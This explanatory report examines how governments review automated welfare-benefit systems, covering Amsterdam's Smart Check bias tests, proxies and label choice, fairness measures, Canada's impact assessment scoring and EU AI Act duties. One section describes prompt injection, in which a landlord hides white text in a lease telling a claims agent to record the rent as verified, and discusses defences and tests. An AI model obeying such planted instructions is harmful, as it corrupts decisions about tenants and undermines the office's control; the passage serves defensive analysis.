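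In March 2022, the Participation Council advised the city to stop the project. This advisory body, which the city has since abolished, had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor for fraud, and objected to processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at only around 3%. The developers removed age and other variables from the model but continued with the project.

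Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved because there was "too much emotion" in the group. But the council had given reasons, and its distrust was not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on a study in which even a right of appeal made benefit recipients only slightly more willing to trust AI in welfare decisions.

### The bias tests and the pilot

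The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications the city received between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which is one of several measures of fairness. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model did not use nationality, so the difference must have come from other characteristics.

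The city also examined its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed the weight it gave to past cases. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those of Western nationals and less to those of non-Western nationals, and they did the opposite among cases that had not. This almost removed the difference in how the model treated the two groups, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city then tested it in a 2023 pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the model was again biased, but in the opposite direction.

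| Who or what screened the applications | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, on past applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, on past applications | Little difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Chance may explain some of this gap, depending on how many applicants the model wrongly flagged. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, it would have wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike. If the model wrongly flagged three in ten applicants, chance would be a poor explanation.

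The accounts of the pilot also disagree about how well the model performed. The Pulitzer Center article says that the model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and to wrongly flag fewer people, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If so, neither account is strong evidence of whether the model was better than the caseworkers. Running the model in shadow mode first would have helped settle the question.

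Part of the problem came from the training data. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A model trained on so many suspicious cases will tend to flag too many ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks that a higher threshold for flagging could easily have fixed this, but that the new bias was harder to explain.

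### Did the review succeed?

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The team had known from the start that it would have to cancel the project if it couldn't correct the bias, and de Koning admitted that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve it. Groot Wassink refused, and the city council agreed with him in April 2024.

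Someone who thinks the review succeeded can point to that decision. The city set a condition, tested the model against it on a limited number of people and stopped when it couldn't show that the model met the condition. Smart Check's pilot lasted months, whereas Robodebt continued for almost three years after serious public criticism. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

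Critics answer that the city could have avoided the pilot. Twenty months earlier, the Participation Council had advised the city to stop. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had objected that correcting one kind of bias could leave others in place, such as bias against migrant women. Elected city council members learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, thought the careful procedures had obscured political questions the city had never settled, such as when profiling is justified.

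The critics are right that the city asked these questions too late. The council's objection to profiling did not depend on the test results, so an early review could have decided whether the city should profile applicants at all. But only a trial could show how this model would treat them, because neither the council nor the developers could have known that the bias would reverse in live use. The developers' tests on past applications had suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

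Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, has another objection to the decision to stop. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than the humans it would replace. Their complaint would be stronger if the pilot had clearly shown the model was fairer than the caseworkers. Still, the city required proof that the model did not discriminate and let the caseworkers continue without such proof. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

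De Zwart also questioned the city's goal. He asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to social assistance but had never applied. Such a program might use many of the same records, but testing Smart Check for accuracy or bias would not have led the city to consider it.

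## What should a review ask about the information a system decides on?

In Amsterdam's Smart Check, other data fields acted as proxies for nationality, and the training data contained far too many suspicious cases. Reviewers can catch such faults before launch if they examine the information as well as the software.

Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) point out in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* that AI systems need digital data to make decisions, while people can decide without it. For example, a caseworker who thinks a tenant's recorded income looks too high can phone her, but benefits software works from whatever figure has been entered.

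### Uses that tenants would expect

Tenants tell the benefits office what they earn and whom they live with so that it can decide their claims. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity as a way to judge whether some further use of such information is acceptable. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that people should gather and pass on information according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) describes those norms by the people involved (the subject, the sender and the recipient), the type of information, and the terms on which it moves. For example, a credit bureau sends a mortgage applicant's credit report to the bank under a waiver she has signed.

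The tax administration sends a tenant's income to a caseworker in the benefits office because the law lets the office check claims. If the office forwarded the same figure to the tenant's landlord, only the recipient would change, but the tenant would have good reason to object. The vendor's training data is a harder case. Tenants who claimed ten years ago expected a caseworker to read their files, but they probably did not expect a company to use those files to build a program that decides other people's claims. Datatilsynet similarly doubted whether NAV's legal basis covered developing its tool.

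The office can't resolve this by pointing to the privacy notice on its form. Nissenbaum argues that a rule requiring organisations to state their purpose protects people very little if the organisation can choose any purpose. A stated purpose such as "administering benefits and related services" would cover almost any use of the information.

A new use of information is not wrong just because it is new. Nissenbaum compares it with the old practice, asking who gains and loses, whether the result is fair, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Housing benefit exists so that people who can't afford their rent can keep their homes. If the software reads tenants' bank transactions, the benefit office may catch more false claims, but some tenants may stop claiming because they don't want officials to see what they buy. The office would have to count those tenants as a failure of the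 scheme, not just as people who strongly prefer privacy.

*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) argues that the theory can't identify harm in an established practice because it relies on norms. If the town has shared benefit claims with the police for thirty years, tenants may well expect the sharing to continue. The criticism is fair, but automation gives reviewers a reason to re-examine old arrangements, because sharing every file every night is very different from sharing a few a year on request.

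Reviewers also need to find out what tenants expect. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that researchers have used surveys with short invented cases to measure which uses of information a population considers appropriate. The office could survey a few hundred tenants this way for much less than the software costs.

### Wrong records and missing people

For each data field, reviewers should find out where the information came from, how old it is and who can correct it. An accurate tax record from last year can still give the wrong current income for a tenant who lost her job in March. Australia's Robodebt scheme produced false debts even when the annual income figures it used were accurate.

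Small error rates also add up. Suppose the software combines five records for each claim, each record is right 98% of the time, and the errors are unrelated. About 96 of the office's 1,000 monthly claims would then contain at least one wrong record. The office could measure this before launch by comparing a sample of old claims with tenants' payslips and leases.

Some people do not appear in the records. Ten years of past claims leave out tenants who never applied or gave up halfway through the form. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this selection bias, meaning the available data differs systematically from the whole population.

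Biased outcomes in training data can lead to far more discrimination than missing groups do when other fields reveal group membership. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares these problems using seven datasets that fairness researchers often use, including records on income, credit and skin conditions. The researchers removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data. Separately, they changed some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, to imitate biased past decisions. They also varied how easy it was to guess a person's group from the other fields. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people led to less discrimination than the researchers had expected from earlier work.

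The researchers introduced these biases artificially, so biases in real records may have different effects. Still, the result suggests that the benefits office should focus on checking whether caseworkers were wrongly strict with self-employed tenants. It can do this by asking experienced staff to decide a sample of those tenants' old claims again without seeing the original outcome. This takes longer than counting the self-employed tenants in its files, which it can do in an afternoon.

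Groups that are missing or barely represented in the data are a serious problem for testing. If only 30 test claims come from tenants in sheltered housing and the software gets 3 of them wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The office would have to collect more of these claims to tell whether the software works for those tenants.

### Fields that reveal a protected trait

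A proxy is recorded information that stands in for a trait the law protects, such as ethnicity or sex. A name can reveal a person's sex, and an address can reveal a good deal about their ethnicity. Several fields together may reveal a trait that no single field does, so deleting the trait from the data often achieves little.

Ceccon and colleagues measure proxies by training a second program to predict the protected trait from the other fields. The benefits office could give this program pairs of tenants, one born abroad and one born in the country, and count how often it correctly identifies which is which. A score of 50% is no better than chance, so the fields would reveal nothing useful about country of birth. If the program is right 95% of the time, the main software could treat the two groups differently without ever receiving a country of birth. The office needs to know some tenants'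 countries of birth to run this test, which is the same difficulty that Datatilsynet described for NAV.

The office can't tell from a high score which fields to remove. Household size may be related to ethnicity, but under the rules it helps determine the amount of benefit. The number of addresses on file has no such role, so the vendor should have to show why the software needs it. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, warn that removing everything affected by past bias can leave little data to use. They recommend drawing a diagram of what causes what, then asking whether the result would differ if the person had belonged to another group. The diagram depends on assumptions that the data alone can't prove, but the office has to state them to draw it.

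A review can also compare how well the software's score predicts different outcomes. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that a developer who tests a program only against an acceptable outcome may approve one that also strongly predicts an outcome it should not. If a fraud score predicts country of birth better than it predicts overpayment, the office has a strong reason to stop.

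Researchers have also asked the public which facts are fair to use. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) did this for predictions of criminal risk, asking about one fact at a time. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, covers six studies of such judgments. In one of them, people cared most about a fact's relevance, its reliability and whether it caused the outcome. People considered race and political affiliation less fair to use than age and health.

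These answers don't apply directly to housing benefit. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected strongly to the use of age, which people in the studies found less troubling than race. A majority may also be comfortable with using a fact that counts against a minority. The office can use a survey to find out which fields it will have to justify to tenants, but public approval of a field doesn't justify using it.

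### What the software predicts

The best-known example of a badly chosen prediction comes from American hospitals, which used commercial software to identify patients with complex health needs and offer them extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

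Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of these programs using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The program did not use race. If a patient scored in the top 3%, the hospital automatically identified them for enrolment in the extra care. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

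The program predicted costs well for both groups, but the hospital had spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The program therefore underestimated Black patients' need for care. The researchers suggest that poverty made it harder for some Black patients to reach a doctor, and that distrust and discrimination may have contributed. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

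Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new programs on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients that each program put in its top 3%.

| What the program predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
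| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three programs would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. Predicting cost was an understandable choice, since the hospitals partly wanted to save money and most of the industry also predicted cost. Doctors corrected little of the bias. They could consider other patients with above-average scores, but 19.2% of the people they enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own records of 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients fell by 84%.

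The benefits software has a similar fault because it predicts what a caseworker would have decided rather than whether the tenant is entitled to the money. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) finds that models trained on such substitutes can inherit and even amplify their bias, and proposes describing each case by criteria defined by experts. The housing benefit rules already contain most of these criteria.

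Past decisions can also change the outcomes a model learns from. Suppose the office wants to know which tenants would lose their homes without help. Its records show that of 100 very poor tenants who received benefits, only 2 were evicted, so a model may treat such tenants as low-risk, even though perhaps 30 would have lost their homes without the money. The usual remedy is to train the model only on tenants who were refused. This works if the refused tenants were like the approved ones in every way that matters and the records capture those similarities. The office must also have refused some very poor tenants, because otherwise its records don't show what happens to them without help.

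Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether AI models handle this problem when asked to write prediction software. They gave tasks in child welfare, healthcare and employment to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When the request gave no hint, none of the six earlier models handled the problem correctly in child welfare or healthcare. The five newer ones did so in 23% of child welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. In 57% of the newer models' child welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not deal with it.

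When the request stated the target, the necessary assumption and the method, 99–100% of responses were correct. So the models could do the work, but someone had to know what to request. Caetano and colleagues say that managers may not be used to stating objectives as precisely as AI requires, since human staff can use common sense when instructions are unclear. Human analysts may not supply the missing detail either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose whichever outcome measure their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. Reviewers should therefore ask the vendor to state in one sentence what the software predicts, and have someone check that the code predicts it.

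### Choosing a measure of fairness

Even when the records are accurate and the target is right, the office has to decide what equal treatment means. Suppose the software flags claims for fraud investigation. Among 1,000 younger tenants, 20% have claimed too much, and among 1,000 older tenants, 10% have. In both groups, the software flags half of those who claimed too much, and half of its flags are correct.

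| | Younger tenants | Older tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed too much | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Innocent tenants | 800 | 900 |
| Share of innocent tenants flagged | 12.5% | 5.6% |

A flag is equally likely to be right for younger and older tenants, so the vendor can say that the software treats both groups equally. But a younger tenant who has done nothing wrong is more than twice as likely to be investigated as an innocent older one, and she can object on that ground.

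This isn't a fault in the programming. If *b* is the share of a group that overclaimed, *f* the share of overclaimers the software finds and *r* the share of flags that are right, then

share of innocent people flagged = f × (1 − r)/r × b/(1 − b)

If *f* and *r* are the same in both groups, the result depends only on *b*. So the groups can match on all three measures only if they overclaim at the same rate, the software never flags an innocent person, or it never flags an overclaimer.

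The office could flag older tenants more readily until it flagged 12.5% of the innocent ones, about 113 people, matching the rate for innocent younger tenants. Suppose the software then found 70 of the 100 older overclaimers. Only 38% of its flags on older tenants would be right, and it would find a larger share of overclaimers among older tenants than among younger ones. Equalizing the first rate would make these other two unequal, and more innocent older tenants would be flagged without any benefit to younger tenants.

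Using a simple rule about overall rates does not avoid the choice. Kusner and Loftus describe an American employment guideline that says each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the office borrowed this rule and counted unflagged tenants as accepted, the rates would be 80% for younger tenants and 90% for older ones, and the software would pass. If the office compared flags instead, the software would seem to clearly fail, because older tenants would be flagged half as often as younger ones.

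The best measure depends on what the result does to people. A fraud flag can delay a tenant's payment, so the share of innocent people flagged deserves most weight. For software that only approves claims, the office should compare how many eligible tenants in each group have to wait for a caseworker. Obermeyer and colleagues reasoned in a similar way when they compared patients' health at the same score, because the hospitals used the score to offer care. The office should choose the measure before it sees the test results, because otherwise the vendor can report whichever one its software passes.

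Reviewers should also question whether the 20% and 10% figures reflect how many tenants in each group overclaimed. The records would show the same figures if 20% of both groups had overclaimed, but investigators had checked every younger tenant and only half of the older ones. The office would then be measuring fairness against a difference that existed only because it had been more suspicious of younger tenants.

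### Facts that the software works out

A tenant may have properly given the office every fact it holds and still object to what it concludes from them. If her records show that her earnings dropped, a second adult left the household and her rent went unpaid for a month, software might infer that she is ill or has separated from her partner, although she has told the office neither. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) warns that appropriate uses of data can still lead to inappropriate inferences. *What's Privacy Good for?* treats this as a weakness of contextual integrity, which was designed for meaningful facts passing between people and does not cover facts that a program infers.

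The benefits office can deal with part of the problem by treating every score or category the software produces as new information about the tenant. It should list each one, say who can see it and how long the office will keep it, and let the tenant correct it. If a caseworker sees a fraud score of "0.61" next to a name for the next five years, the score may affect decisions that nobody intended it for.

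Outsiders often can't see enough of a system to complete such a list. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), which examines the screening of airline passenger records, therefore adds a category for "incomplete flows". Reviewers of the benefits software could also mark what the vendor won't explain, and refuse approval if any of it could cause a tenant to lose her benefit.

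### Documents that an AI agent reads

The questions so far assume that the office knows which records the software will use. But an AI agent that handles claims might open tenants' emails, read landlords' attachments and search the web. *Privacy Conductor* points out that nobody knows in advance which documents such an agent will access. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent may work in several settings at once, so it is hard to say beforehand whose norms apply.

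An agent can easily carry information from one setting to another. A tenant might explain in an email to an office that she missed a deadline because of depression. If the office's agent later mentions the reason when writing to her landlord about the delay, it reveals something the office had a right to know but the landlord did not. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes the same problem in AI systems with long-term memory, where health information from one conversation could appear in an email to a colleague.

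Outsiders can also use documents to give the agent instructions. A landlord could put white text on a white page of a lease, telling the agent to record the rent as verified. A caseworker would never see the text, but the agent might follow the instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that it violates contextual integrity. That theory helps explain the problem, because a landlord may tell the office what the rent is but should not tell it what to decide.

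Reviewers can ask who can write to each source and what the agent may do with what it finds there, since they can't read every document in advance. For example, the agent could be allowed to take a rent figure from a lease and nothing else. According to *Privacy Conductor*, some recent defences enforce limits of this kind outside the model, which seems wiser than relying on the agent to recognise a trick. The office can also test the agent with invented claims. *Capable but Careless* (2026) describes a test in which agents must share some information to finish a task and withhold other information that shouldn't be shared in that setting. An agent could complete every claim and still fail this test badly.

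### Datasheets and the EU's rules on data

Someone has to write the answers down where later users of the data will find them. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for this in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet records why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it.

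From the benefits office's datasheet, a reader might learn that the data covers 120,000 claims, that the recorded outcomes are caseworkers' decisions which nobody has checked, and that tenants never agreed to the data being used for training. The reader would then know that the software predicts decisions rather than entitlement. But a datasheet contains only what its authors know and are willing to admit. Ceccon and colleagues note that most such forms are descriptive, and propose adding measurements of biased outcomes and proxies.

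The European Union has made part of this work a legal duty. Article 10 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to high-risk systems trained on data, including those public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Developers must examine where the data came from and why any personal data was originally collected. They must also state what the data is supposed to measure, look for gaps and for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If nothing else will reveal a bias, Article 10 lets developers use sensitive information such as ethnicity to find and correct it, under strict conditions.

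These duties cover many of the questions in this section, and the duty to state what the data measures could have exposed that the hospitals confused cost with need. However, Article 10 does not specify which measure of fairness to use. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the law leaves developers to guess how much checking is enough. Canada's government instead uses a questionnaire to score the risk in a system's data.

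Article 10 also places its duties on the developer, so the town has to ask the vendor for its findings before signing the contract. The vendor must take account of where customers will use the software, but it may not know that a third of this town's tenants are seasonal workers who receive their income in four months of the year. The caseworkers know this, so the reviewers should ask them.

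## What assessments do governments require before a system decides?

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since April 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about people. An impact assessment is a written forecast of a system's effects on people, and Canada's is a questionnaire. The answers produce a score, which determines how many experts must examine the system, who has to approve it and whether it may decide cases without a person. The government publishes the full scoring method, so anyone can work through an example by hand. The Directive doesn't bind towns, but the government lets anyone reuse the questionnaire, so the benefits office could fill it in.

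### Which systems the Canadian rules cover

The Canadian rules cover advice as well as decisions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive applies to software that contributes at any point to a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if an officer makes the final decision. The guide's examples include software that sorts applications by complexity, summarises a file for an officer or recommends an outcome. The benefits office would therefore need an assessment for any of the four jobs it might give its software, even ranking claims.

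The Directive exempts software that only automates calculations or applies legal criteria that take no judgment, such as a minimum age of 18. A scheme like Robodebt could escape assessment under this exemption, since income averaging is a calculation. The law didn't provide for averaging, so a careful official would have concluded that the scheme needed an assessment, but an official who wrongly believed averaging was lawful could have concluded that it didn't. The Directive also requires departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage, but only about systems it covers.

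In Canada, a pilot needs an assessment if its results affect real people. Under that rule, Amsterdam would have needed one before its pilot of Smart Check. It could have run the same model in shadow mode without one, because nobody's claim would have depended on the output. This rule seems sensible because it lets a department gather evidence early without exposing anyone to the system's mistakes.

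The Directive binds about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the law that created it. But Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide by a company that sells help with these assessments, calls the agency one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making software. Departments can also ask a government review board for exceptions. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly changes them. The government amended the Directive in June 2025, and *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting an American risk framework to Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

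### How the score works

The questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk across six areas. The table shows the tool's maximum score for each area.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

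The impact questions cover matters such as people's rights, health and finances, and how long a decision's effects last. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, meaning what the department has done to reduce the risks. Consultations account for 10 of these points, and measures such as audit trails, an appeals process, privacy safeguards and checks that the data is representative account for the other 67.

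Mitigation affects the result only if the department earns at least 80% of the available points, which is 61.6, or 62 in whole points. The score is then

risk points × 0.85, with 62 or more mitigation points

risk points, with fewer

The department divides this by 169 to get a percentage, which places the system at one of four levels.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
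| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Experts who must review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Who may make the final decision | The software | The software | A person | A person |
| Who approves its use | A senior official | A senior official | The head of the department | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Directive's April 2023 edition requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the later amendments, keeps this rule and adds that people must be able to override the software at every level. Under the draft, an assistant deputy minister approves Level II systems, but Button says that the deputy minister, who heads the department, must approve them.

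### One more mitigation point

Suppose the office wants software that can refuse claims as well as approve them, and the office's answers add up to 90 risk points. The software's level then depends on what the office does to reduce those risks.

| Mitigation points | Score | Percentage of 169 | Level | Who may refuse a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 90 | 53% | III | Only a caseworker |
| 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II | The software |

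With 61 points, a caseworker has to make each of the 200 refusals a month, but with 62, the software can send the refusal letters itself. The head of the organisation may also no longer have to approve the software. Both scores require at least one expert reviewer. The 62nd point might come from a privacy measure that doesn't affect whether a refusal is correct.

It is reasonable to give some credit for mitigation, because safeguards reduce harm and a department that got no credit for them might do less. A department must also adopt many safeguards to reach 62 points. But the total treats all safeguards as interchangeable, and since 67 points are available elsewhere, an office could reach 62 without consulting any tenants. It would be safer to use the score before the deduction to decide whether a person is needed, and let mitigation reduce the other requirements.

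The benefits software is not an unusual case. A system with 87 to 99 risk points, a range that covers about a third of Level III, falls to Level II if it earns the deduction. The deduction also moves half of the scores in Level IV down to Level III. With it, a system with 149 points, or 88% of the maximum, falls to Level III and no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval.

The weights also allow a system with severe effects to score low. Software that scored the maximum for both its impact on people and the kind of decision it made would have 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. It would need another 27 points from other areas to reach Level III. Most such systems would probably score some of those points, because they tend to use sensitive information. Still, a tenant's loss of her flat fits the Directive's description of Level III decisions, whose effects are often ongoing and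 difficult to reverse, and the software that refused her claim could be rated Level II.

### When nobody knows the answer

Under the questionnaire's instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it.

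Suppose the office's software would score 90 if staff knew everything about it, but the vendor won't answer questions worth 6 points. The office records 84, or just under 50%, which puts the software at Level II before any deduction. The vendor's refusal thus helps the office avoid a requirement for human decisions, and an office that never looks for a problem gets a lower score than one that investigates and finds it.

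The instruction is easier to defend early in a project, when many answers don't exist yet. Departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to confirm that it describes the system they built. A low provisional score does little harm if the second round corrects it. But the instruction applies to the second round too. By then, a department that still can't answer a question about risk should have to choose the highest score, or at least explain the gap to whoever approves the system.

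### Peer review and publication

Reviewers can correct a score that is too low. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* instructs them to first check the answers against the department's documents. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. They then examine the data, fairness, privacy, security and model, and write a report that separates major problems from minor ones. Level IV systems require at least two independent reports.

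Button criticises the Directive because departments assess their own impact levels and nobody independent verifies them. This is right about Level I systems, which need no reviewer, but too strong for Level II and above, where the reviewers' first task is to verify the level. A department that understates its risks enough to reach Level I also avoids the reviewer who might have noticed. The deduction for mitigation makes this easier. A system with 44 to 49 risk points belongs at Level II, but with 62 mitigation points it falls to Level I, and nobody has to check whether the mitigation answers are true.

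The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest that reviewers must disclose, and recommends experts from outside the department. It also warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. Before launch, the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme receives the reviewers' report and the department's response. The department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason.

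The guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review. In the earlier example of a national agency, the drawbacks of a three-month review outweighed its expected benefits. But a review need not delay the launch by its full length. The guide advises departments to plan for the review from the beginning and start it once there is enough of a system to examine, while staff are still finishing other work.

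Before launch, the department must publish the final questionnaire and the peer review on a government website. It can replace the review with a plain-language summary if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure. Intellectual property is the most worrying ground, because a vendor could use it to hide criticism of its product from the people the product will affect. At Level II and above, the 2024 draft also requires a department that refuses someone a benefit to give that person the main reasons, including how officers used the software's output.

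One of the published forms, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model used on employment insurance claims, shows how uneven the answers can be. Asked how it will keep the system confined to the needs it was meant to address, the department replies that strict adherence to the Treasury Board's rules is crucial and that those rules require a rigorous approval process. This is circular, since the form is part of that process. The department then adds that staff manually check a random sample of claims for which the model predicts no change in benefit. This second answer is far more useful because it describes a check that a reviewer can verify and that can find mistakes in claims officers would otherwise not have examined.

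### Do Canadian departments comply?

Outsiders can't easily check compliance from the published assessments because they can't tell how many there ought to be. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, written while Parliament was considering an AI bill, reported that departments had published only 18 assessments since the Directive began. Departments may have widely disregarded the rules, or they may have had few new systems that needed an assessment.

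In November 2025, Canada published a register of all the government's AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed its 409 entries from 42 institutions and found that government staff use 86% of the systems internally, to work more efficiently. Many of these may not contribute to decisions about anyone, so we can't treat the gap between the 409 systems and the 18 assessments as a failure to comply. The register gives each system's purpose, users, developer and data sources, among other details. But Das and colleagues don't mention an impact level among them, which a reader would need to connect an entry with its assessment.

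They also found that the register contains little information about the people who work with these systems, such as their discretion, their training or how they handle uncertain results. In their view, this omission presents AI as a reliable tool rather than a source of decisions that someone might contest. The criticism is reasonable, though the government also had other uses for the register in mind. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) says that it will help departments plan and avoid duplicating work. A tenant who found her benefits office in such a register would learn that software was involved, but not whether the caseworker could overrule it.

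The Directive's April 2023 edition is vague about penalties, allowing any measure under the Financial Administration Act that the Treasury Board considers appropriate. The 2024 draft drops that provision. Button reports that the government's own periodic reviews have noted the lack of independent enforcement. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the June 2025 amendments strengthened senior officials' accountability, as well as testing and monitoring. These changes may resemble those in the 2024 draft, which would require an official to approve a summary of how the system is fair and effective and send it to the Treasury Board Secretariat before launch. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overruled the software. These records could help the next reviewer because they describe what the system did rather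 than what its designers expected.

The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team in charge of the questionnaire calls it a work in progress. The scoring has faults, but anyone can find them because the government publishes how the score is calculated, which is an advantage over less formal assessments.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some organisations to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or set the price of life and health insurance. It doesn't apply to systems that help run critical infrastructure. Benefits software counts as high-risk, so a town in the EU would have to assess it before using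 it.

The town would have to describe how it will use the software, for how long and how often. Using information from the vendor, it would list the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they might suffer. It would also explain how staff will oversee the software and what the town will do if those harms occur, including how tenants can complain. This assessment suits the benefits office better than the developer's duties under Article 10 do, because its caseworkers already know about groups such as the town's seasonal workers.

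The Act lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases. If forty towns buy the same program, the others may want to copy the first town's assessment. That would save work, but if the first town had no seasonal workers, it would have had no reason to consider them. A sensible compromise would be for the towns to share the parts about the software and each write their own list of who might be harmed.

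Once the assessment is complete, the town must notify a national regulator of the results, using a template that the Act requires the EU's AI Office to develop. The town doesn't have to wait for the regulator's approval, and Article 27 doesn't specify how serious a harm must be before a deployer has to abandon its plans. A town could accurately predict that some tenants will wrongly lose their benefits, describe a complaints procedure and go ahead. The template will therefore matter a great deal. A template of tick boxes would produce forty similar documents, but one that required the expected number of wrongful refusals would be hard to complete without doing some tests.

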